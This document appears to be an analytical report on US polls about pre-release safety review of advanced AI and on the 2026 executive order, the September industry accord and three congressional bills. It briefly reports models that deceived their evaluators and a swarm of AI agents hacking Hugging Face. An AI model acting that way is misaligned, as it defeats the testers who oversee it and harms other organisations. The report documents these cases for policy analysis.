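In 2025 and 2026, six other organizations asked Americans about testing AI before release. Five each described a particular policy, and support ranged from 71% to 89%, compared with 68% in AIPI's question 15. The sixth, Gallup, asked who should do the testing, and 48% picked the government.

Advocacy groups that favor regulating AI sponsored two of these surveys. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports the progressive group's poll, and ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) covers only Republican voters. Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* describes the conservative think tank's YouGov poll. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll that the survey company paid for itself. Vigers and Lall's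 *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a survey that Gallup worked on with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American technological leadership.

The remaining organization, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, takes no positions on policy. It published its 2025 questionnaire and results as *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and asked about the same policy again for *Common Ground 2026* (2026).

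| Sponsor | Dates | Sample | What respondents considered | "Not sure" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported by Vigers and Lall | April–May 2025 | Adults, probability panel | Who should test AI systems before release (several answers allowed) | Not reported | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Program for Public Consultation | July 30–August 7, 2025 | 1,202 adults, opt-in panels | A government test that AI making important decisions about people must pass before use | Not offered | 79% for, 20% against |
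| Demand Progress | September 6–11, 2025 | 2,000 adults, online | Companies must prove their systems are safe before release | 12% | 76% for, 12% against |
| Program for Public Consultation | February 11–26, 2026 | 2,509 adults, opt-in panels | A government test, as in 2025 | Not reported | 78% for |
| Institute for Family Studies | May 7, 2026 | 1,000 Americans, opt-in panel | White House vetting of AI systems for safety | 14% "neutral" | 82% for, 4% against |
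| ARI | May 8–10, 2026 | 750 Republican voters, online | Independent testing required by law, voluntary testing, or no testing standards | Not offered | 71%, 17%, 12% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in panels | Formal government review or light-touch oversight | 12% | 68%, 20% |
| Verasight | June 18–19, 2026 | 1,690 adults, mixed recruitment | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | Not offered | 89% for, 11% against |
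| Verasight | June 18–19, 2026 | The same adults | Federal authority to block a system found to pose a risk | Not offered | 80% for |

Verasight recruits some of its panel members by contacting random addresses and phone numbers, and others through online targeting, so its sample falls between an opt-in panel and a probability sample.

### The Maryland survey, with arguments from both sides

The Maryland survey of 2025 is the best guide to what Americans think after hearing a debate about testing. Respondents spent about 20 minutes on it, starting with a briefing on AI's benefits, such as greater efficiency in many industries and possibly life-saving drugs, and its problems, such as biased decisions and stolen data. They also read that the government could act only after a product had harmed people, or try to prevent the harm, as it does by requiring tests of new drugs. AIPI offered nearly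 the same choice in question 15, with the same comparison to drug testing.

The proposal covered new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or insurance coverage for a treatment. The government, or an independent body it had verified, would test each program for legal compliance, security, privacy and bias. Respondents read twice that a program which failed "would not be approved for general use".

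Before deciding, they rated ten arguments, which alternated between the two sides. The percentages show how many found each one convincing.

| Arguments for the test | Convincing | Arguments against the test | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should prevent harm, as it does with drugs and chemicals | 83% | The government should wait for clear evidence of a problem, and these programs are nothing like new drugs | 60% |
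| Companies cut corners on safety to beat their competitors | 84% | Companies can respond faster than the government and have promised to test their products | 64% |
| AI errors have already done irreversible harm, such as false accusations of benefit fraud | 84% | Existing laws already make companies liable for harm | 62% |
| Companies have used AI to harm customers, for instance by denying valid insurance claims | 82% | Companies that harm customers lose them, so the market will solve the problem | 59% |
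| Many AI programs treat some groups worse than others | 77% | Federal bureaucrats could build their own bias into the tests | 69% |

The warning about bureaucrats was the opponents' most convincing argument and the last one respondents read. Since 79% then favored the test, at least 48% must have found the warning convincing and favored the test anyway.

Some of this support was lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, 70% of respondents rated the proposal above 5, and another 15% rated it exactly 5, which the questionnaire labeled "just tolerable". At least 9% therefore favored the proposal but found it tolerable at best.

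Republicans (84%) and Democrats (81%) favored the test about equally, but only 63% of independents did. Half of the independents had heard little or nothing about concerns over AI, compared with about a third of Republicans and Democrats. Independents were also less impressed than the average respondent by every argument on either side.

Young adults were slightly more supportive than older ones, with 84% of those aged 18 to 34 in favor and 80% of those 65 and older. But in AIPI's question 15, support was lowest among the youngest voters, at 53%. The "not sure" option explains part of the difference, because about 64% of AIPI's young voters who picked a side chose review. The difference in subject may explain some of the rest, since young people apply for a lot of jobs and loans. AIPI's result for young voters doesn't mean that they dislike tests of AI in general.

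The Maryland result answers the objection that question 15 gave respondents only a short case against review. Respondents in that survey read five developed arguments against testing, and 79% still favored it. In question 15, about 77% of those who picked a side chose review. The similar results could be a coincidence, since the two surveys described different policies, but they give no sign that a fuller debate would turn people against testing.

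The survey didn't test the objection about China, because none of its five opposing arguments mentioned foreign competition. Foreign competition is a weaker reason to leave loan software untested than to release an advanced model quickly. The harms in the survey were also more ordinary than a cyberattack or a bioweapon. Someone could want the government to test the program that rejects insurance claims and have no view on whether it should test the next version of ChatGPT.

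The survey is also not an independent check on AIPI's respondents, because the center used opt-in panels too, including Cint's. It does, however, track opinion over time. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 81% favored such a test in March 2024. Support was 79% in the summer of 2025 and 78% in February 2026, so it barely changed during two years of rapid progress in AI.

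### A federal agency in competitive districts

In July 2026 the center released surveys of 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts, conducted between May 27 and June 25. The Program for Public Consultation asked about a new federal agency that would monitor AI programs, try to anticipate problems, define best practices and enforce regulation. Support ranged from 75% to 83% across the states and districts, compared with 80% in the national survey that February. In the least favorable places, 66% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats were in favor.

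The margins of error ranged from 2.9 to 7.6 points, so a spread of eight points could easily arise by chance. The results give little reason to think that voters differ from one competitive district to another.

An agency with these duties would not have to review anything before release, so the 80% doesn't measure support for review. The result does help explain why so many Californians were unsure about the new regulator in AIPI's SB 1047 poll, since people who have read what an agency would do, and the arguments about it, seem comfortable with the idea.

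AIPI's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports a similar number from states with competitive Senate races, where 81% preferred guardrails and 6% preferred no regulation. Like question 26 of the June survey, the question offered an easy choice and concerned regulation in general.

### Two polls from May 2026

The Institute for Family Studies ran its poll on May 7, the day after Kevin Hassett compared AI review to drug approval. It found that 82% supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety and 4% opposed it. The institute described this as a margin of 20 to 1, but that ratio is sensitive to small changes. With one more point of opposition, it would have been about 16 to 1.

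The Daily Signal first reported the Institute for Family Studies poll, and a week later it wrote that officials still disagreed about what the proposed order should contain. Its sources said vetting might apply only to companies seeking government contracts, and perhaps only to those that agreed to it. We therefore can't tell from the 82% whether people wanted compulsory vetting.

The poll is more useful on party loyalty. When the proposal came from the White House, 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported it. The Institute for Family Studies also asked, without mentioning the White House, whether AI systems should be evaluated for their effects on national security and on children and families. Overall support was 88% and 87%, and Trump and Harris voters were equally in favor. This is consistent with some Harris voters having held back because the proposal came from the White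 House. But the later questions also named things to protect, so removing the White House wasn't the only change.

A day after that poll, Morning Consult began interviewing 750 Republican voters for ARI. Asked to choose among three approaches, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% wanted companies to test their own systems voluntarily and 12% wanted no testing standards. AIPI's result for Republicans was similar. In question 13, 62% preferred required review and 24% preferred voluntary review, so 72% of those with a preference wanted it required.

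ARI's question about an FDA-like review shows how a pollster can get above 90%. The other main option was government approval. Both options required review, and the 50% and 41% who chose them add up to 91%. Voters who preferred voluntary testing had to answer "neither", and only 9% did. Two questions earlier, 29% of the same people had rejected legally required testing, so at least 20% of the sample rejected a requirement and then chose one, perhaps because they thought the question was about which kind of review was better.

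ARI also asked Republicans to choose between quotations from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. They preferred Bessent's promise to "make sure that things stay safe" over Sacks's line about letting the private sector "cook" by 71% to 12%, though Sacks has made stronger arguments than the one quoted.

### Independent experts or the government

In Gallup's survey, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to test its own. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the 52% who didn't choose the government weren't necessarily against government testing. Still, AIPI's question 15 didn't offer independent experts as an option, and some of the 68% would probably have preferred them.

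Other surveys also suggest that Americans favor independent reviewers. Among ARI's Republicans, 85% supported independent audits of advanced AI companies, compared with 77% for the federal testing plan attributed to Trump. Verasight found 89% support for review by an independent third party, the highest figure for any review before release. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans most trusted independent experts outside both government and industry to regulate AI.

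The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found a less clear preference. When asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, Americans most often named international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations, with AI companies fourth.

A law could combine these approaches by requiring companies to hire independent testers that meet a government standard. Many Americans seem to want both public and private involvement. In a Fox News (2026) poll, 85% of registered voters said the federal government should have at least some responsibility for regulating AI, and 85% said the same of the tech industry. Gallup found that 54% wanted the government to make rules for AI companies and 53% wanted companies to create shared rules. AIPI's questions made respondents choose between the two, so the results show which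 side they lean toward but not how many would like a mixture.

### Power to block a release

Question 15 left open what would happen to a model that failed its review. Three other surveys asked about this more directly:

- In Maryland's proposal, an AI program that failed its test could not go into general use, and 79% were in favor.
- Verasight found 80% support for federal authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk.
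- Among ARI's Republicans, 81% would let the government delay a release if national security experts had determined that the system posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. Only 8% would not.

These large majorities suggest that most people who support review would accept a reviewer with real power. But in both the Verasight and ARI questions, someone had already found the system dangerous, and few people would want the government to do nothing at that point. It is harder to decide what should happen when the company disputes the finding.

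When the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49% of adults in Verasight's survey said the government should generally have the final say, 16% said the companies should and 35% weren't sure. At least 31% of adults therefore supported a power to block dangerous systems but didn't say the government should have the final say on safety. Most of those who didn't choose the government were unsure, and the government led the companies by about three to one.

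This makes approval power less secure than the 80% result would suggest. A company whose model failed review would almost certainly say the reviewers had made a mistake, and public debate would then be about the question with the 49% result.

### Surveys on regulation in general

Of the surveys with random samples, only Gallup's asked about testing before release, while the others asked about regulation more broadly. Fox News drew its respondents from a national list of registered voters, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center used a probability panel. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey from September. The table also includes two less favorable results from online polls, one from a survey RMG Research conducted for the Napolitan News Service (2026).

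| Sponsor | Dates | Sample | What respondents considered | "Not sure" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported by Vigers and Lall | April–May 2025 | Adults, probability panel | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 11% | 80%, 9% |
| Demand Progress | September 6–11, 2025 | 2,000 adults, online | More government oversight even if progress is slower, or faster progress with less oversight | 23% | 54%, 23% |
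| Napolitan News Service | March 9–10, 2026 | 1,000 registered voters, online | Bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict regulation that might let countries like China lead | 23% | 43%, 33% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March and June–July 2026 | 1,330 and 1,320 adults, probability panel | Whether government action to regulate AI has been too little, too much or about right | 1% | "Too little" 65%, then 68% |
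| Fox News | May 15–18, 2026 | 1,002 registered voters, random sample | Protect public interests even if innovation slows, or promote innovation even if risks increase | Under 1% | 80%, 19% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24–27, 2026 | 1,202 adults, random telephone sample | Require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | About 5% | 86% for, 9% against |

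In the table, 80% to 86% of respondents in random samples put safety or the public interest ahead of speed, compared with 69% on question 14, AIPI's closest equivalent. If opt-in panels attracted people who were unusually fond of regulation, we would expect the online polls to show more support than the random samples, not less. The wording differs too much to measure any bias, but these results don't suggest that AIPI's panels inflated its results.

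Quinnipiac's 86% doesn't measure support for pre-release review, because the question didn't specify who would write the standards, who would check that companies met them, or whether companies had to meet them before release. The question is still useful because it mentioned a downside, which AIPI's question 15 did not do for its review option. In the same Quinnipiac survey, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

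The news had also grown more alarming by then. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The article also reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China, and that the poll did not make clear how they would weigh this against safety.

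Annenberg's second survey, which began five days after AIPI's fieldwork ended, found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That 22-point gap is almost twice the gap in question 15. Annenberg's respondents were in effect judging what Trump's government had done, and Democrats had an extra reason to be critical. In both surveys, only 8% thought the government had done too much.

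Two autumn surveys also found broad support for government action on AI, but they add little on review before release. Navigator Research found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. Gallup (2026) surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026 for a successor to its 2025 study, but it describes the topics as AI use, trust, training and AI's effects on the economy and society. Gallup's 2025 survey remains the best probability-based evidence on who should test AI before release.

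### The weakest results

The poll for the Napolitan News Service found the least support. In it, 43% thought limited regulation was the bigger risk, while 33% chose strict regulation that might allow a country like China to lead. That ten-point lead is much smaller than the 48-point lead in AIPI's question 15. The Napolitan question included the strongest argument that AIPI left out, and it called regulation "strict" without mentioning safety or anything else the rules would protect.

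It was also a question about risks, so it is hard to infer support for a policy from the answers. A voter could worry more about losing to China and still want the government to test a few of the most advanced models. But the result suggests that opponents of review would do better to talk about China than about red tape.

The Demand Progress survey is more informative because the same people answered two similar questions. In the first, 76% said companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release. They had just read a question about AI developing weapons and blackmailing users, which may have raised that share. When they were next asked to choose between oversight and speed, 54% wanted more government oversight even if progress was slower. At least 22% of adults therefore wanted proof of safety but did not choose more oversight when it could mean slower progress.

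Some of them may have objected to slower progress. But Gallup also told its respondents that AI might develop more slowly, and 80% still prioritized the rules. The two questions differ mainly in what the slower option offers. Gallup's offered "rules for AI safety and data security", which the government would maintain, while the other offered "government oversight". Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment found the same preference for safety as a goal over government control as a means.

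No AI company or trade association sponsored any of the polls in these tables. The published results may therefore lean toward review, since advocacy groups choose questions that suit them and publicize the answers they like. Opponents have the same opportunity, which the California Chamber of Commerce used in 2024 when it promoted Bold Decision's poll against SB 1047.

### Why support runs from about 60% to 90%

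Support for a policy of testing or review before release ranges from 59% in AIPI's question 11 to 89% in Verasight's survey. Much of the difference comes from how pollsters treat undecided people. Respondents to question 11 could say they weren't sure, and 18% did, while Verasight's respondents had to support or oppose independent review. Excluding undecided people raises support to 72% in question 11 and 86% in the Demand Progress result, and narrows the range from 30 points to 17. This calculation assumes that undecided people would split like everyone else, but they might well be more skeptical.

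Part of the remaining difference comes from who would do the reviewing. Verasight asked about independent review, while AIPI asked about government review, which puts off people who distrust Washington or the president. The results also differ because AIPI's question 11 included an argument against review, whereas Verasight's question on independent review and the Demand Progress question on proof of safety included no opposing argument.

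Differences between the samples probably matter less. Verasight and Demand Progress sampled all adults, while AIPI sampled likely voters, who might be expected to be surer of their views. But in the Demand Progress survey, 76% of adults and 79% of registered voters wanted proof of safety, a difference of only three points.

The balance between supporters and opponents varies much less across surveys than the headline figures suggest. In every survey that asked people to accept or reject testing before release, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. This was true of Republicans in ARI's survey, even if everyone who preferred voluntary testing is counted as an opponent. It was also true of the Maryland respondents who had just read the best arguments against testing, and on all five of AIPI's questions about government review.

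## What a formal review would be, and what the government adopted

In question 15, respondents could choose "safety review" without deciding what the reviewers would do. Anyone drafting a law or an executive order has to decide this, and the details determine how much the review improves safety and what its downsides are.

### Choices the poll left open

A drafter first has to decide which models count as "the most advanced". The simplest rule uses the cost or computing power of a model's training, as California's SB 1047 did with its $100 million threshold. Developers know these figures before the model is tested, but they are only a rough guide to danger because developers keep finding cheaper ways to train capable models. A rule based on what a model can do is a better guide to danger, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the rule covers it.

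AIPI's question 15 asked about review before "wide release". In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos preview to about 50 organizations but did not release it widely. Such a review would not yet have applied to Mythos, although someone who stole the model, or a careless partner, could already have done harm with it. A law could instead require review before a company shares a model with anyone, or before its own staff start using it.

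The company, an outside auditor or the government could run the tests. The company's own staff know the model best but have a stake in the result. An outside auditor has less of a stake, but still has one if the company picks and pays it. Government testers can use secret intelligence, for example about how foreign hackers attack power companies, but agencies struggle to match AI companies' salaries.

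Some risks are also much easier to test for than others. To measure hacking ability, testers can give a model software with known flaws and count how many it exploits. They can't let anyone build a biological weapon to see whether the model helps, so they rely on partial substitutes. Loss of control is even harder to test for, because testers need to know what a model would do when nobody is testing it. Running a fixed set of tests might take days, while looking for unexpected abilities could take months.

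Finally, someone has to decide what happens after the tests. Under voluntary review, a company may decline to submit its model. Under required review, it must submit the model but may still be free to release it whatever the reviewers find. That still puts some pressure on the company, since it would find it hard to defend itself in court if it ignored a bad report and the model then caused harm. Approval power lets the government forbid the release.

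A government with approval power can require companies to wait for its approval before releasing a model, or it can let them release the model unless it objects by a deadline. If reviewers fall behind, the first approach delays safe models, while the second lets untested models reach the public.

### The comparison with drug approval

Among Trump's officials, Kevin Hassett made the drug comparison most explicitly, on May 6. Others apparently made it too, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some administration officials publicly likened the plan to an "FDA for AI". AIPI then used the comparison in question 15 without explaining how drug approval works.

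Testing a new drug normally takes years. A company first tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then tells the FDA how it plans to test it on people. If the agency doesn't object within 30 days, the company may begin. Human trials usually have three phases. The company gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to learn about doses and side effects, then to perhaps a few hundred patients, and then often to thousands, many of them in randomized comparisons with a placebo or an existing treatment.

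The company then sends the FDA its results, the proposed label and details of how it will make the drug. FDA staff check the evidence and approve the drug if it works for its intended use and its benefits outweigh its risks. For a new kind of drug, the agency aims to finish this last step in eight months to a year. Afterward the company must report serious side effects, and the FDA can demand more studies or withdraw its approval.

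Congress has tried both defaults with drugs. Under a 1938 law, a company could generally start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere, Congress made companies wait for the agency's approval and show that their drugs worked. So someone who likes the comparison between AI and drugs could want either default for AI.

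The FDA mostly doesn't run drug trials itself. Companies pay for the trials and the government examines the results, an arrangement that would suit AI because developers already test their own models. An AI reviewer would also have less to judge. The FDA decides whether a drug is both safe and effective, while an AI reviewer would only need to decide whether a model is too dangerous.

The comparison with drug approval fits less well for use. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, at particular doses. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and the same skill that lets a bank find holes in its software also lets a thief find them. Doctors may prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but a doctor still decides whether the patient gets the drug. Reviewers of AI models would have to pick a few dangerous uses and test for those.

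The evidence would also be weaker than a drug trial's. A randomized trial measures how often a side effect occurs in people much like future patients. AI testers usually try hard to find out what a model can do, and if they fail to get dangerous help from it, they may only have used the wrong methods. Being in a trial also can't change how a drug behaves, but AIPI's own report mentions models that deceived their evaluators.

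Updates are the biggest practical problem. A pill keeps the same formula for decades, and its maker needs the FDA's permission for major changes. AI developers change their models constantly and connect them to new tools, which can make even an unchanged model much more capable. Applying the drug rule strictly to AI would mean a new review every few weeks. The FDA already lets makers of medical devices that contain AI get approval in advance for a planned range of changes. An AI law could do something similar and require a full review only when a model's abilities rise by more than an agreed amount.

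An AI model is easier to withdraw than a drug if it runs on the company's own computers, because the company can switch it off within hours. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, withdrawal is harder than with a drug because nobody can recall the copies. The case for review before release is therefore much stronger for those models.

### The June 2 order

Trump nearly signed an earlier version of the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that on May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. The law firm Jones Walker writes that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, objected by phone in the hours before the ceremony. Trump then postponed the signing, saying the order "gets in the way of — you know, we're leading China". Frazier and Rozenshtein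 point out that even this draft disclaimed any power to compel companies.

The version Trump signed twelve days later was similar. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences in the part about advanced models. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14. The signed order allows up to 30. He also added the secretary of commerce to the officials the agencies must consult.

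Much of the order concerns the government's own computer security. The part on advanced models, in the text that the White House published, works like this:

1. Within 60 days, agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. They also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
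2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that level. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, against attack.

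News reports, including AP's, described the 30 days as a period before public release. In the text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could get the model considerably later. The sequence resembles what Anthropic did with Mythos, except that the government gets access first.

The order covers only part of what AIPI's respondents had read about. The NSA decides which models are covered based on their cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at designing biological viruses would fall outside the process. The order also specifies no consequence for a bad result. It gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days, but sets no passing grade and requires no report.

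The developer also has to start the process. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if reviewers run out of time to find the risks. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of the new work.

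Under a separate clause, nothing in that part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Tech Policy Press reads this as forbidding an FDA for AI. That is right about the order, which officials can't use to create a licensing system. But Congress could still create one, and agencies keep whatever powers other laws give them.

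Lawyers who advise AI companies still took the order seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but stresses the extensive procedures it sets up, including the NSA's classified tests. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. It also suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

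### What has happened since

The 60 days ran out on Saturday, August 1. The following Monday, an official said that the administration had finalized the voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House did not publish it. Wang (2026) wrote in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House also had not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would begin using the framework. The document was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

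Members of Congress attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director spoke about the agency's key role in the program but did not say which companies were participating, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

Some secrecy makes sense, because if a hacking test were published, developers could train for it and attackers could learn what to try. It is less clear why the government needs to hide how long a typical review takes or which companies take part. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the order has led to a serious examination of any model.

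CAISI's separate agreements are a little clearer. In 2024, when the office was still called the AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing the results or include every leading developer. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI review their models before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

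The June order does not mention CAISI, though. It gives the main jobs to the NSA, the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency, and has them consult the head of CAISI's parent institute. Voters who said in AIPI's question 32 that they supported establishing CAISI in law may have thought of it as the government's main AI tester, but the order gives the NSA more authority.

### Control without a formal process

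Although the written policy was voluntary, the administration twice restricted an advanced model. According to Jones Walker, the administration blocked Anthropic on April 30 from expanding Project Glasswing, which gave selected firms access to Mythos. Anthropic announced an expansion on June 2, the day Trump signed the order.

The other case came on June 12, the day after AIPI finished its interviews. That week, Anthropic had publicly released Fable 5, a limited version of the more powerful Mythos 5, which few customers could use. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, and that the company took both offline to comply. Anthropic said the directive arrived that afternoon and did not specify the national security concerns.

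Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This position is not surprising, since the company had already supported compulsory safety rules, which would also bind its competitors. Still, its complaint describes a real difference between approval power under a law and an order that doesn't specify its grounds.

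A commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* sees "no obvious basis" in existing national security laws for making companies submit models for testing. But the government can evidently use export controls to restrict who may use a model. It can therefore force a model offline more easily than it can require testing before release, which is roughly the reverse of what a formal review would do.

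### The September Accord and its deadlines

On September 29, Trump signed a one-page agreement at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies promised to have "robust internal controls" and to work with outside auditors. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

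The Accord originally had no dates. The White House announced several after the companies met with the administration's AI task force on December 3. A Reuters article, published by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By the same day, each will announce how it plans to introduce controls that keep its models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to check its compliance.

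These promises are more concrete than those in the June order, and the public will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies also set their own standards. An auditor could do everything the Accord requires without examining a model before its release, so the Accord is closer to supervised self-regulation than to the review in question 15.

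### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on advanced models that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each bill would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who would do the testing and whether a company would have to wait for permission.

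The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, announced it on July 23 with three sponsors from each party. The bill grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages that critics had attacked for overriding state laws, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The July version would have let a federal official suspend a model's development or deployment, but it would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for advanced models. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported the revision. The revised bill relies on independent organizations to check models and sets no binding federal safety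 standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use independent testers, but a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This makes it the closest of the three to how drugs have been approved since 1962. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That description fits the way the administration treated Anthropic, but it is hard to reconcile with an order that rejects licensing.

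The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

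The table matches these measures to the nearest option that AIPI gave its respondents, with question numbers in parentheses.

| Measure | Who tests | Voluntary or required | Can the government stop a release? | Nearest option in AIPI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, from 2024 | Government | Voluntary | No | Voluntary review (13) |
| June 2 order | Government | Voluntary | No | Voluntary review (13) |
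| June 12 directive to Anthropic | No published test | Compulsory | It restricted users after release | None |
| September Accord | Companies and auditors they hire | Voluntary | No | Light-touch oversight (15) |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | Required | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Parts of required review (13) and company testing (31) |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Required | Yes, and companies must wait for approval | Safety review (15), with approval power |
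| SAFE AI Act | Government | Required | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Safety review (15), with approval power |

By December 2026, the government had not adopted a required review before release. Its policy roughly matched the voluntary review that 22% of voters preferred in question 13, while 65% preferred required review.

Other bills deal with different AI systems. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The required evaluation is closer to the tests for loan and hiring software in the Maryland survey than to a review of the most advanced models.

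### Arguments over compulsory review

The main argument for mandatory review is that a reckless company gains an advantage by skipping review, and a voluntary system cannot stop it from doing so. Defenders of voluntary review can reply that all the leading American developers have been cooperating, and that the government set up its framework in two months, far faster than Congress could pass a law. But cooperating has been easy so far, because nobody has publicly asked a company to give up a profitable release because of a voluntary test.

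Delay is the most obvious drawback of review. The industry officials who wanted 14 days instead of 90 were worried about it, and a month is a long time when competitors release new models every few weeks. Delay can also hurt safety, since defenders have to wait for a tool that would help them fix their software. Supporters of review can answer that the government could run its tests alongside the company's own, and that giving trusted partners early access lets defenders start before attackers do. This answer works for a 30-day review, but it would be a poor one if the process took as long as drug trials.

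Trump objected because of China. If American companies have to wait for review and Chinese ones don't, the argument goes, the United States loses part of its lead to a rival that won't be more careful. One reply is that China regulates its companies too. The commentator in SecureWorld's article notes that China began requiring filings for generative AI services in 2023, and that the European Union has required documentation from developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. But a filing is not a safety test, and Chinese officials may care more about political content than about hacking. A better reply is that a stolen or misused American model would also help China, and reviewers could catch weaknesses in a company's security before an adversary does. How much a month's delay would shrink the American lead depends on the size of that lead, which neither side can measure precisely.

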